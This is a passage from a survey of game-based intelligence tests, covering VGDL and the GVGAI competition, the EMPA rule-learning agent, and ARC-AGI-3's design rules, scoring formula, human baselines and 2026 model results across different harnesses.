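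Schaul and colleagues defended giving simple games the most weight, which seems strange for a measure of intelligence. They argued that complex games are so much more numerous that together they still carry substantial weight, and that an agent that fails at simple games is not general. They also expected many random games to be pointless, because every agent would fail the impossible ones and solve the trivial ones. Such games indeed don't affect the ranking, but if they make up most of the sample, a tester needs a very large one to tell two agents apart.

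A game's weight also depends on the rule language. Noughts and crosses takes two pages in GDL and six lines in Ludi, a language made for board games. So the same game can count as complex in one test and simple in another, and a game that the language cannot express gets no weight.

### The Video Game Description Language

Schaul later developed the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), for arcade-style games on a two-dimensional grid. A VGDL file lists the objects, what happens when two of them touch, and the conditions that end the game. Here is a small example in plain words instead of the language's own notation:

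```
OBJECTS
  blue     moves when the player presses an arrow key
  grey     stays still
  red      moves at random
  gold     stays still
  green    stays still

INTERACTIONS
  blue touches grey                   blue steps back
  blue touches red                    blue disappears
  blue touches gold                   blue picks up gold
  blue touches green, holding gold    green disappears

END CONDITIONS
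  no green left    win
  no blue left     loss
```

A second file lays out each level, with one character per square. Changing a line of the rules makes a new game, such as one in which red chases blue, or one in which green needs three pieces of gold.

A program that receives this text can plan a win before making a move: fetch the gold, avoid red and touch green. A player who sees only coloured squares must first find out which square is theirs. They may learn to avoid red by losing. If they touch green before fetching the gold, nothing happens, and they have to think of trying green again later.

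VGDL became the basis of the General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that contests on a single game had rewarded developers for tailoring programs to that game, and that the founders wanted to make such tailoring impossible. Developers practised on public games, and the organisers then ranked their programs on ten secret games, with five levels each, kept on a server. The organisers needed a new set of secret games for each contest.

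Programs never saw the VGDL text, but in the competition's main track they received a simulator that could copy the current state, apply an action to the copy and return the result. A program could find out that red objects were deadly by dying in a copy. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. YOLOBOT, which picks among several sub-programs to suit the game, won four of the first eight single-player contests. These contests tested fast planning in unknown games but hardly tested learning, because programs could get the results of their actions from the simulator without learning the rules.

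A learning track without the simulator began in 2017. Programs had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game before playing two others. Only four programs entered, and a basic learning algorithm won. In 2018 the organisers made the three games public, kept only some levels secret and let developers train for as long as they liked. One group sent the only two entries. On one game, none of the learning programs scored a point. On another, the organisers' sample DQN, the Atari learner from 2015, had mostly learned the layout of a practice level. It averaged 61.5 points on a secret level that closely resembled that one, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two.

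Some later tests gave the player the rules. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) uses 118 of the competition's games to test language models, but includes the VGDL rules in the prompt, translated into ordinary sentences.

### Learners that infer the rules

A learner can also try to discover a game's rules. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, a program that does this. EMPA represents its "theory" of a game as a VGDL description, and at first it treats every description it can express as equally likely. For a game with ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible descriptions.

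As it plays, EMPA favours descriptions of the game that would have produced what it has seen. It explores by planning routes to contacts it has not yet observed. When it picks something up, it treats contacts between its own figure and other objects as unobserved again, because carrying a key, for example, may change what a door does. It plans its moves by using its best current description as a simulator.

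The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, made up of 27 original games, 17 of them from the competition, and variants of each. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours changed from person to person. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and space bar, that each game had several levels, and that they should figure out how to play. Twenty people played each game, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported having played it before. They scored learning efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step.

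EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of the games. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player had to collect three keys before reaching a door. People and EMPA could finish all its levels within 2,000 steps, while the improved DQN needed 800,000 steps to reach the third level and never got past it.

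EMPA started with a lot of built-in knowledge. Its designers gave it the language in which the games were written, a list of possible interactions, and the assumption that objects of the same colour behave alike. They also told it which object it controlled and which objects were walls. It did not have to interpret a picture, and the game waited while it planned, whereas people played in real time. The experiment is good evidence that a learner given the right set of possible rules can find the actual ones in about as many moves as people need. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how well the approach would work on games whose rules fall outside that set.

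In a smaller experiment that added advice, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025, *Language and Experience*) had 120 people play five of ten VGDL games each, with 15 lives to complete the four levels of a game. Without advice, the median player solved the game within ten lives in nine of the ten games. A theory-based learner similar to EMPA solved all ten. The improved DQN solved no levels, but ten lives is almost no training for such a network. An agent running on Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, solved at most one level in any game, and none in seven of them.

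People varied widely around the median. In a game where the player had to combine objects to make new ones, a quarter of the players tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the learner, while 40% failed to finish two levels. Reading a note from one earlier player cut people's median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. A planner that had the true rules solved most games in its first life, so nearly all of the learner's difficulty was in discovering the rules.

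The newest of these experiments, Botos and colleagues' *Reason to Play*, tested reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on VGDL games. Several models got their first win as quickly as people did, but they won fewer levels overall. People solved 75% of level-instances (one player's attempt at one level), the reasoning models between 11% and 65%, EMPA 64%, and the improved DQN 28%.

People had 60 seconds on each level and then moved on whatever the result, so they saw all nine levels of every game. A model had to win a level twice in a row to advance, so a model that got stuck early also missed the later levels. This favoured people, but the models had no time limit, and their prompt included a general description of grid games and hints about discovering rules. The study did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

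The models' written reasoning shows some of the learning as it happened. In one run with a bare prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 listed the objects it might be controlling, pressed "up", and saw which one moved. When Botos and colleagues switched off reasoning and gave the model only its past observations and moves, its share of levels solved fell from 65% to 18%.

After their first win on a level, people improved more than the models did. They took a median of 32 steps for each further win on that level, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours.

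The researchers also tested whether the models' internal activity predicted the activity in the people's brain scans. It did so about ten times better than the activity of the learners trained from scratch, although the correlations were low, at most about 0.1. This part of the study is of little use for understanding learning, because the researchers cleared the models' context at every step, so the activity reflected how the models represented the board at that moment.

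Rules can sometimes be inferred without playing. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) gave language models recordings of nine VGDL games and asked them to write the rules. When models first described the causes and effects in a game and then translated that description into VGDL, their rules were preferred in up to 81% of blind comparisons with rules written directly. The preferred rules can still be wrong, and a model that only sees recordings cannot test its guesses by trying moves.

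### What a rule language assumes

A formal rule language contains no pictures or stories, but its designers still decide what a game can be. In EMPA's version of VGDL, objects affect each other only by touching, and a game ends only when some kind of object runs out. Schaul and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that GDL is biased towards board games and that another language could express only games like *Pac-Man*, and they asked for a variety of languages. The bias is not always a fault, since rules about solid objects, contact and pursuit match core knowledge and so make the games fair to people. But if a program's designers build in the same assumptions, its score overstates how much it had to learn.

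Familiar games have also entered through the people who write in the language. Competition games include adaptations of *Pac-Man* and *Sokoban* alongside new ones, as *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games* (2019) notes. The 90 games in the EMPA experiment show both the copying and a partial remedy:

| VGDL game | What it copies | One of the variants |
|---|---|---|
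| Aliens | *Space Invaders* | The player wins by destroying their own base |
| Frogs | *Frogger* | No logs on the river, so the player throws mud to build bridges |
| Zelda | *The Legend of Zelda* | Elves carry the key and the door, and run away |
| Lemmings | *Lemmings* | A mole digs the tunnels, but becomes a deadly snake if it touches a lemming |

Even when coloured blocks replace a game's pictures, a person who has played many games may recognise *Frogger* from rows of squares sliding sideways, or guess that a block that vanishes on contact opens something elsewhere. The variants weaken that advantage because the remembered solution no longer works.

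A pretrained model's training data may cover both the original games and the VGDL versions, since researchers have published the games' descriptions. Replacement names can also carry meaning. Botos and colleagues replaced object names with colour names, and when a gold object killed DeepSeek V3.2's character, its reasoning output suggested that something called "GOLD" might have been treasure. Human players saw only a coloured square. Świechowski and colleagues prepared versions of their GDL games with numbered placeholders or random strings in place of names, which would avoid this problem.

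The 2011 proposal intended games to be drawn at random, but people wrote the games and variants used in all the learning experiments above. In 2017 the competition invited programs that could invent rules, and received no entries. Language models may change this, but they can also reproduce existing games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes 360 games that a system built from rules on Wikipedia, including Achi, a board game from Ghana. The researchers checked that related games differed from each other. The games are new to a program that starts with no prior knowledge, but a pretrained model may have been trained on the same articles.

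### Rules that change without warning

In all these tests, the rules stay the same while a player learns a game. Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that this makes them too easy as tests of general intelligence. They also object that in most general game-playing contests the agent has a model of the game to search, which accounts for much of its performance.

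They borrow the economists' term Knightian uncertainty, which describes situations where nobody can put a probability on what may happen, unlike the roll of a die, where the odds are known. In a game of Knightian uncertainty, the effects of actions, the rewards, and even the available actions and observations can change abruptly at any point. Their example is a chess game in which the rook suddenly starts to move like a bishop or a king. A program's trained judgment of positions would become useless, while a person would notice the odd move and adjust.

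The proposed benchmark is less demanding than the definition. An agent trains on standard chess, then faces variants such as randomised starting positions, and finally a different game such as poker or backgammon. It sees perhaps five to ten demonstration games of each new one and gets no simulator. The rules change between games, not during them. A pretrained model would also already know something about poker, so the last step would be a much harder test for a learner that starts from scratch.

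Small tests with changes during play already exist in Warrier and colleagues' grid worlds and in Xu and colleagues' *Baba Is You* levels, where people coped with the changes far better than Gemini 3 Pro did. A designer still has to choose the changes. If every rule could change at any moment, nothing a player had learned would help with the next move, so a usable test has to keep some rules fixed. People who share the designer's sense of what usually stays the same will therefore have an advantage.

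## ARC-AGI-3: games built to need no cultural knowledge

Many of the VGDL games derive from arcade games because their designers knew arcade games. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted games that didn't derive from existing ones. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that it had to hire eleven developers, who designed the games by hand, following a list of things to leave out. The collection, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and contains 135 games.

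"ARC" stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and "AGI" for artificial general intelligence. The foundation's two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are static puzzles. The player sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. All the evidence is visible from the start, whereas in a game the player has to look for it and may also have to work out the aim.

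Existing games would also have allowed this, but the ARC Prize Foundation objected that the Atari tests had never included a truly hidden set of games.

### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game uses only some of the possible controls, which are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) reports four possible actions per turn in a game with arrow keys and 4,096 in a game with clicks.

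Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation made the games turn-based because it wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, not perception. A move may set off a short animation, which the player receives as a series of frames.

The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explain only how to reply. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers get the same text. Both are told which actions are available, but not what counts as winning or that this is an ARC test. The only confirmation that they have won a level is that the next one appears.

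### One game, level by level

The public game ls20 uses the four arrow keys. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, worked out its mechanics from the game's code and replayed recordings of people playing it. The map has a goal marked with a small pattern. The lower left corner of the screen shows a second pattern, which they call the key because the goal opens only when the two patterns match in shape, colour and orientation. With six shapes, four colours and four orientations, there are 96 possible keys.

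A newcomer might go through the first level like this:

1. The player presses an arrow key. A piece moves, and a bar at the edge of the screen gets shorter.
2. The player walks to the goal, which does not let the piece in.
3. The player steps on a white cross, and the pattern in the corner turns.
4. White frames light up around both patterns, which now match.
5. The player walks into the goal, and the second level appears.

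If the bar runs out first, the player loses one of three lives. Each later level keeps these rules and adds something:

| Level | What is new | Human baseline (actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, the pattern to match, the turning tile and the bar of moves | 22 |
| 2 | Moves use up the bar twice as fast, and two tiles refill it. The pattern needs three turns, and no white frames light up | 123 |
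| 3 | A tile that changes the pattern's colour, and two strips that throw the player to the next wall | 73 |
| 4 | A tile that changes the pattern's shape | 84 |
| 5 | One of the changing tiles moves along a track with every action | 96 |
| 6 | Two goals, and all three changing tiles move | 192 |
| 7 | Fog covers everything more than twenty cells from the player | 186 |

A player can finish the first level without understanding it, by stepping on the cross out of curiosity and then wandering into the goal. In the second level, one turn is not enough and no frames signal a match, so the player has to know that the patterns must match.

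Aioanei and colleagues also studied 18 recordings from workshops in Hannover of people who finished the game. In 17, the player paused for longer than usual after the pattern first turned. In 9, the player turned it again before entering the goal, although the level needs only one turn and a second spoils the match. A player who does this gives up progress to learn what the tile does, though Aioanei and colleagues acknowledge that the second turn may have had other purposes.

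### What the designers left out

The ARC Prize Foundation allowed the games to rely on core knowledge, which it says includes symmetry, rotation, bouncing and the difference between inside and outside. It excluded all other knowledge it could identify, so that the games would test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge.

The games exclude numbers, letters, pictures of recognisable things such as flowers and keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Letters would help anyone who can read them, including any model trained on text. Most people who saw a drawn key would know what to fetch, as in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. But the rule excludes only the picture. In ls20, something still has to match before a way opens, and this will be more obvious to a player who has met many locked doors.

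The designers also had to avoid any likeness to existing games, because a player who recognises a game already knows its aim. This rule also helps keep models from mistaking a new game for a familiar one, though not reliably. Kamradt told Push to Talk that in early tests language models mistook the games for Battleships or *Pac-Man* and could not correct the mistake.

Three more rules follow from the lack of instructions. The first level has to teach the player how the game responds, so the designers made it easy and accept that random moves may sometimes win it. Each game needs several mechanics, because a player who has understood one learns nothing more from a bigger map that uses only that mechanic. The difficulty has to come from combining what earlier levels taught. For example, the fifth level of ls20 requires changes of shape, colour and orientation in one trip. Every game has at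 least six levels, and a person should be able to finish it in about 20 minutes.

Each game is named with a four-character code, and the foundation keeps its longer working titles private because they could hint at the aim. The blog post *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) shows how much a title can reveal. It calls ls20 "Pathfinder" and calls vc33, a game in which the player shifts white tiles between containers, "Overflow".

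### Testing for novelty and for luck

A rule that games must be new needs some way to decide when two are too similar. The foundation compared the programs that solve them. Suppose that one game takes a program of length *A* to solve, another takes a program of length *B*, and a single program of length *J* solves both. The two games are probably too alike if

$$J \le \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)$$

If the separate solutions take 300 and 500 lines, for example, a joint program of 400 lines or fewer counts against the pair. The lines saved represent what a player could carry from one game to the other. This reasoning resembles Chollet's use of program length to measure prior knowledge.

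This is a lenient test. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so if *A* and *B* are the shortest possible solutions, *J* cannot be shorter than the longer of the two, which is at least half their combined length. Two games with equally long solutions that share four-fifths of their code would pass, because the joint program would be 60% of the combined length. People rarely write the shortest possible solution, so the test can catch a little more in practice, but it mainly catches pairs that are the same game with different maps. It also compares the benchmark's games only with one another. To check for similarity to commercial games, the foundation relies on the judgement of its staff, who review a written description of each game before anyone builds it.

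The second check is whether a player could win by luck. The foundation's software plays each game with up to a million random moves, and it must not complete any level after the first. It also draws a map of the game in which points are possible states of the board and lines are moves between them. From this map it can estimate how often random play would win, and the foundation's limit is 1 attempt in 10,000. The first level of ls20 exceeds this limit, with a chance of exactly 1 in 355, but the rule for opening levels permits it.

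The threshold resulted from a trial version with six games in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reported that brute force could beat some of them, and the winning entry in its competition took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. Rudakov and colleagues' program did no learning. It recorded every state it reached and returned to the nearest one with an untried move, which works because the same move in the same state always has the same result. With up to 96,000 actions per game, it typically completed 30 of the 52 levels. A limit on random wins does little against such a systematic search, so the foundation also counts moves.

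### Public games and hidden games

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The 55 semi-private games are for testing companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the content leaks. The other 55 are fully private and are used to score the foundation's competition. Lukas Donkers, one of the designers, told Push to Talk that competitors must submit their code, which plays the private games on the foundation's servers.

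A score on the public games means very little. The foundation showed this by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on them. It has also published 342 recordings of people playing these games, which future models may train on.

Keeping some games hidden would not be enough if they resembled the public ones. A company could have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The model would then have practised almost everything the hidden set could contain without having seen any of it. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, deliberately or not.

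Its published evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. That test stores colours as digits, and the prompt gave the model only the digits, without naming the test or explaining the code. The model's reasoning still mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the correct code, so the model had seen ARC material in training and recognised the format. This doesn't show that it had trained on similar puzzles, because it could have learned the colour code from ordinary articles and programs about the test.

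The foundation therefore made the private games harder than the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics, few of them shared with the public set. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. But outsiders can check whether games follow the design rules only on the 25 public games, which are the easiest, and must trust the foundation about the other 110.

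### How the score works

The foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. An action is anything the player sends to the game, including a level restart, according to *Memento 3* (2026). Thinking does not count, so a model can reason for an hour between moves without affecting its score. The foundation calls counting only actions an "opinionated decision". It argues that actions are also a proxy for the data a player uses and the risks it takes. It reports the cost of each run separately.

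For each level that the player completes, the score compares the human baseline *h* with the number of actions the player took, *a*:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An uncompleted level scores 0. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores in which the first level has weight 1, the second weight 2, and so on, because later levels require more of what the game teaches. The weights add up to 15 in a five-level game, where the last level is worth a third of the score, and to 28 in ls20, which has seven levels. A game's score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

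| Case | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A level takes a person 10 actions and the AI 100 | (10/100)² | 1% for the level |
| The AI completes every level with twice the human count | (1/2)² on each level | 25% for the game |
| The AI completes three of five levels at human pace, then gets stuck | (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 | 40% for the game |

The first case is mostly theoretical. To save money, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level, so a run on its official leaderboard would end at 50 actions and earn nothing for that level.

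The foundation's technical paper gives two different maximum scores for a level completed in fewer actions than the human baseline. Its text sets the maximum at 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current documentation, sets the maximum at 115%, and Aioanei and colleagues describe the competition's rule the same way. A player reaches that maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

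Suppose a player easily beats the human count on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes twice the human count on the last. The game score is 85% under the documented rule. It would be 96.5% under the paper's formula and 75% with no bonus.

The weights also mean that early experiments lower the score only a little. In the first level of ls20, a player who turns the pattern once too often needs three more turns to restore the match. Each turn means stepping off the tile and back on, so the experiment adds at least eight actions. A player who would otherwise have matched the baseline of 22 actions now takes 30 and scores 54% for the level. Because the first level has only 1/28 of the weight, this lowers the game score by less than two points.

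### The human baseline

The human figures come from 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Members of the public received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for every game they finished. Each person had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before. Staff asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes and ended the attempt after 30. The sessions involved 486 people and 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, according to the foundation's paper.

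About ten people tried each game. For every level, the foundation ranks those who completed it by number of actions and uses the median as the baseline. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four people the baseline is the third-lowest count.

The standard was stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best player and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. The foundation gave two reasons for it in its report on the human testing. In at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that could rule out the shortest solution, so a very low baseline partly rewarded luck. Also, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still could not reach 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point.

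### Can people really do all of it?

ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "Humans score 100%", compared with 0.26% for leading AI models. In *momom2's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to produce the result. A game qualifies if at least two of its roughly ten testers finish every level, and the testers who fail do not lower the human score.

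The published data on the public games support this. Players completed the whole game in 145 of the 342 plays listed (42%). All ten players of one game finished it, while in two other games only two people did. In ls20, 6 of 13 players finished, and the rest got stuck at various points. Even if all 13 had matched the baseline on every level they completed, the limit on scores for incomplete games would have kept their average to 56%. From the foundation's graphs, momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

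The foundation replies that its claim is about whether people can solve the games. In a small group that it had not picked for skill, at least two people, and usually five or more, solved each game without training. This fairly answers whether an untrained person can learn these games. It does not show that 100% is a typical human score, and nobody has scored 100% across the whole set, since each tester played only about nine games.

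Failing to finish a game is also weak evidence that the person couldn't. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, far short of the time limit, and people were free to drop a hard game and earn their $5 on an easier one.

According to momom2, the baseline is also noisy and may be close to perfect play in some games. It does rest on very few people in the late levels of hard games, because it counts only players who reach them. For ls20, though, the baseline looks moderate. Aioanei and colleagues list how many actions six people from the Hannover workshops took on each of the first five levels, and 21 of the 30 counts are below the baseline. But all six finished the game, so they were better than average players, and some may have played it before.

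### Is the squared penalty too harsh?

Squaring sharply lowers the scores of slow players. One of the Hannover players completed the second level of ls20 in 475 actions, against a baseline of 123, and would score 7% for it. According to momom2, the foundation penalises results below the human level this way "for no reason", and the score becomes informative only as a system approaches human performance.

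The foundation gives two reasons for squaring the ratio. Without squaring, a player who needed twice as many actions as a person would still get 50%, and the measure would hardly separate nearly human play from much poorer play. The foundation also wants systems that try everything to score almost nothing. The squaring was a late addition, recorded with the level weights in a 9 March 2026 update to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart*, about two weeks before the launch.

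Squaring can change which of two players scores higher over a whole game, though not on a single level. The player in the table who finished all five levels at half the human pace gets 25%, and the one who got stuck after three levels gets 40%. Without the squaring, they would get 50% and 40%. The formula thus favours learning half the game quickly over learning all of it slowly, though which is better is a matter of judgement. The score alone doesn't show how much of a game a system learned, so readers also need the number of levels completed.

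### Testers who know video games

The testers were adults living in or near San Francisco in the 2020s, and most of them had probably played video games. The foundation says it selected nobody for special training or ability, and that its participants varied in age, education, income and occupation. So they were not a group of experts, but they could still have brought more than core knowledge to the games.

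Sawtell-Rickson noticed how much prior knowledge he was using when he tried to write a program for the trial version of ls20. He easily saw that a row of small purple dots showed the remaining moves, that it was part of the display, not the map, and that it would shrink. A program has to be given these facts or work them out. When he showed the screen to ChatGPT, it suggested that the dots might be a progress or health bar, which is close, but it mistook three red squares in the corner for the buttons that close and minimise a window.

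Knowledge of this kind also gets into AI systems through their developers. Aioanei and colleagues prompted their model to treat bars at the edge of the screen as timers unless the evidence suggests otherwise. ARC-AGI-3's design rules keep letters, keys and flowers off the board, but its games still use the video game conventions of limited moves, lives, levels and a goal to reach.

These conventions probably make the human baseline lower than it would be for people who had never played a video game. The foundation could measure the effect by comparing the action counts of adults who have little experience with video games with everyone else's.

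## ARC-AGI-3 results during 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score on its semi-private games was 0.50%. By December one model had scored 100%. Models improved a great deal in those months, but the foundation also changed how much it let them remember between moves, and the effects of the two changes are easy to confuse. A score on this test depends on the model, the set of games and the harness, so the table gives all three.

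| Date | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own, with more memory | 38.3% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
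| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| 4 December | Tufa Labs | Fully private | Its own, offline | 72.56% |

The December figures come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, but it gives one score per model without identifying the harness. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter.

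### The rule against harnesses

At launch the foundation did not count scores that depended on special software. Its own program sent the model the screen and a five-sentence prompt, read a move from the reply, and offered no tools. The foundation called this condition "no harness", although the program was itself a minimal harness. In this condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

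The ARC Prize Foundation wanted the official leaderboard to show how a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for, like a person taking a test they have never heard of. A developer who has seen the public games can build solutions to them into a harness. A developer who knows only what the games are like can still write general strategies for them or train a model on thousands of similar invented games. In either case, the score would partly measure the developer's work.

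The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, compared with 0% without a harness. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

The foundation concluded that models can read the grid well enough, since Opus 4.6 could play once it had a suitable strategy, and that success on games a harness's builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second, because neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on. The Duke harness helped greatly on one of them and not at all on the other.

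ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers post scores they measured themselves, lists 50.2% for the Duke team's agent over the 25 public games. Perfect scores on three games would contribute only 12 points, so unless the team had seen more games by then, much of what it built also worked on unfamiliar games. The team's harness mainly contributed memory, since it let the model use Python code to search its past screens and moves but contained no solutions.

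### What the model forgot between moves

GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record 7.8% in July. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was so low, because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. When OpenAI's researchers reviewed Sol's attempts, they found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

A reasoning model writes out its thinking privately before it replies, and OpenAI found that the official harness discarded this thinking after every move. The harness kept Sol's past moves and brief notes but not the plans and deductions behind them, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell Sol could see at most about the last 42 screens, while the human baseline for the second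 level of ls20 alone is 123 actions.

OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, replaces the history with a summary when it grows too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI gives only a combined score, so the effect of each setting is unclear. It also estimated from the foundation's recordings that the average human tester scored 48%, compared with the 100% in the launch announcement.

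The foundation replied that its official scores leave out every company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Part of the dispute was whether the foundation had used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. If it had, the July comparison between Sol and Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, was not quite like for like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the ARC Prize team instead credited Opus 5's stronger logical reasoning. The model had turned games into algebra, written its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

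### Two official harnesses

On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and announced that it would report both kinds from then on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes them by what the model keeps. On the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's maker has designed. For Astra, these are compaction and private reasoning that carries over from move to move in a form outsiders cannot read. By default, the foundation adds no tools, such as code execution or web search, to either harness.

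The foundation reports two scores because the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does when used as its maker intended. The foundation still expects a future artificial general intelligence to be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness at its highest reasoning effort, and 99.9% with the adapter at a lower one. The foundation makes a single run at each setting, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between the harnesses was large at every setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the adapter with no reasoning beat the standard harness with maximum reasoning by 34 points. At the "none"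 setting there should be little private reasoning for the adapter to keep, so most of the gain presumably came from a fuller record of the game.

Memory matters because each level builds on the ones before it. A model that no longer has the first levels in its context must use actions to rediscover what a tile does. This lowers its efficiency, and the scoring formula squares efficiency, which lowers the score further. If the model uses five times the human number of actions, the run ends and every later level scores zero.

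The Next Web also criticised many outlets, including itself, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, a 55-point gain that a change of harness cannot explain.

By December the leading models no longer differed much in their adapter scores. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%, within three points of GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that on the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and Argon scored 49.8%. Smaller and cheaper models were still near the bottom. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%.

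### Rules written as shorthand and as programs

ARC Prize published some of the notes that Astra wrote to itself. In the game s5i5, the player clicks controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured pieces, and Astra devised a shorthand for them. The last note in the table is from another game, wa30.

| Astra's note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | The level, how far the hub has turned, and the lengths of the pieces |
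| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan of three changes, in order, to the pieces of colours 8 and 10 |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | Which cell to click for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The turn, the player's position, and that the player is carrying nothing |

Astra's notes fit the rules and the plan into a few characters, which is useful to a player that can keep nothing else. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

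The foundation also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its early testing partners. PRO-LONG lets a model run its own code, so the model can write a game's rules as a program. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added a second for combat rules and a third for moving guards. It used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen.

Several of the best harnesses on the community leaderboard work in much the same way:

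1. The agent stores every screen and move in a log.
2. It writes a program that expresses its current guess about the rules and predicts what each move will do.
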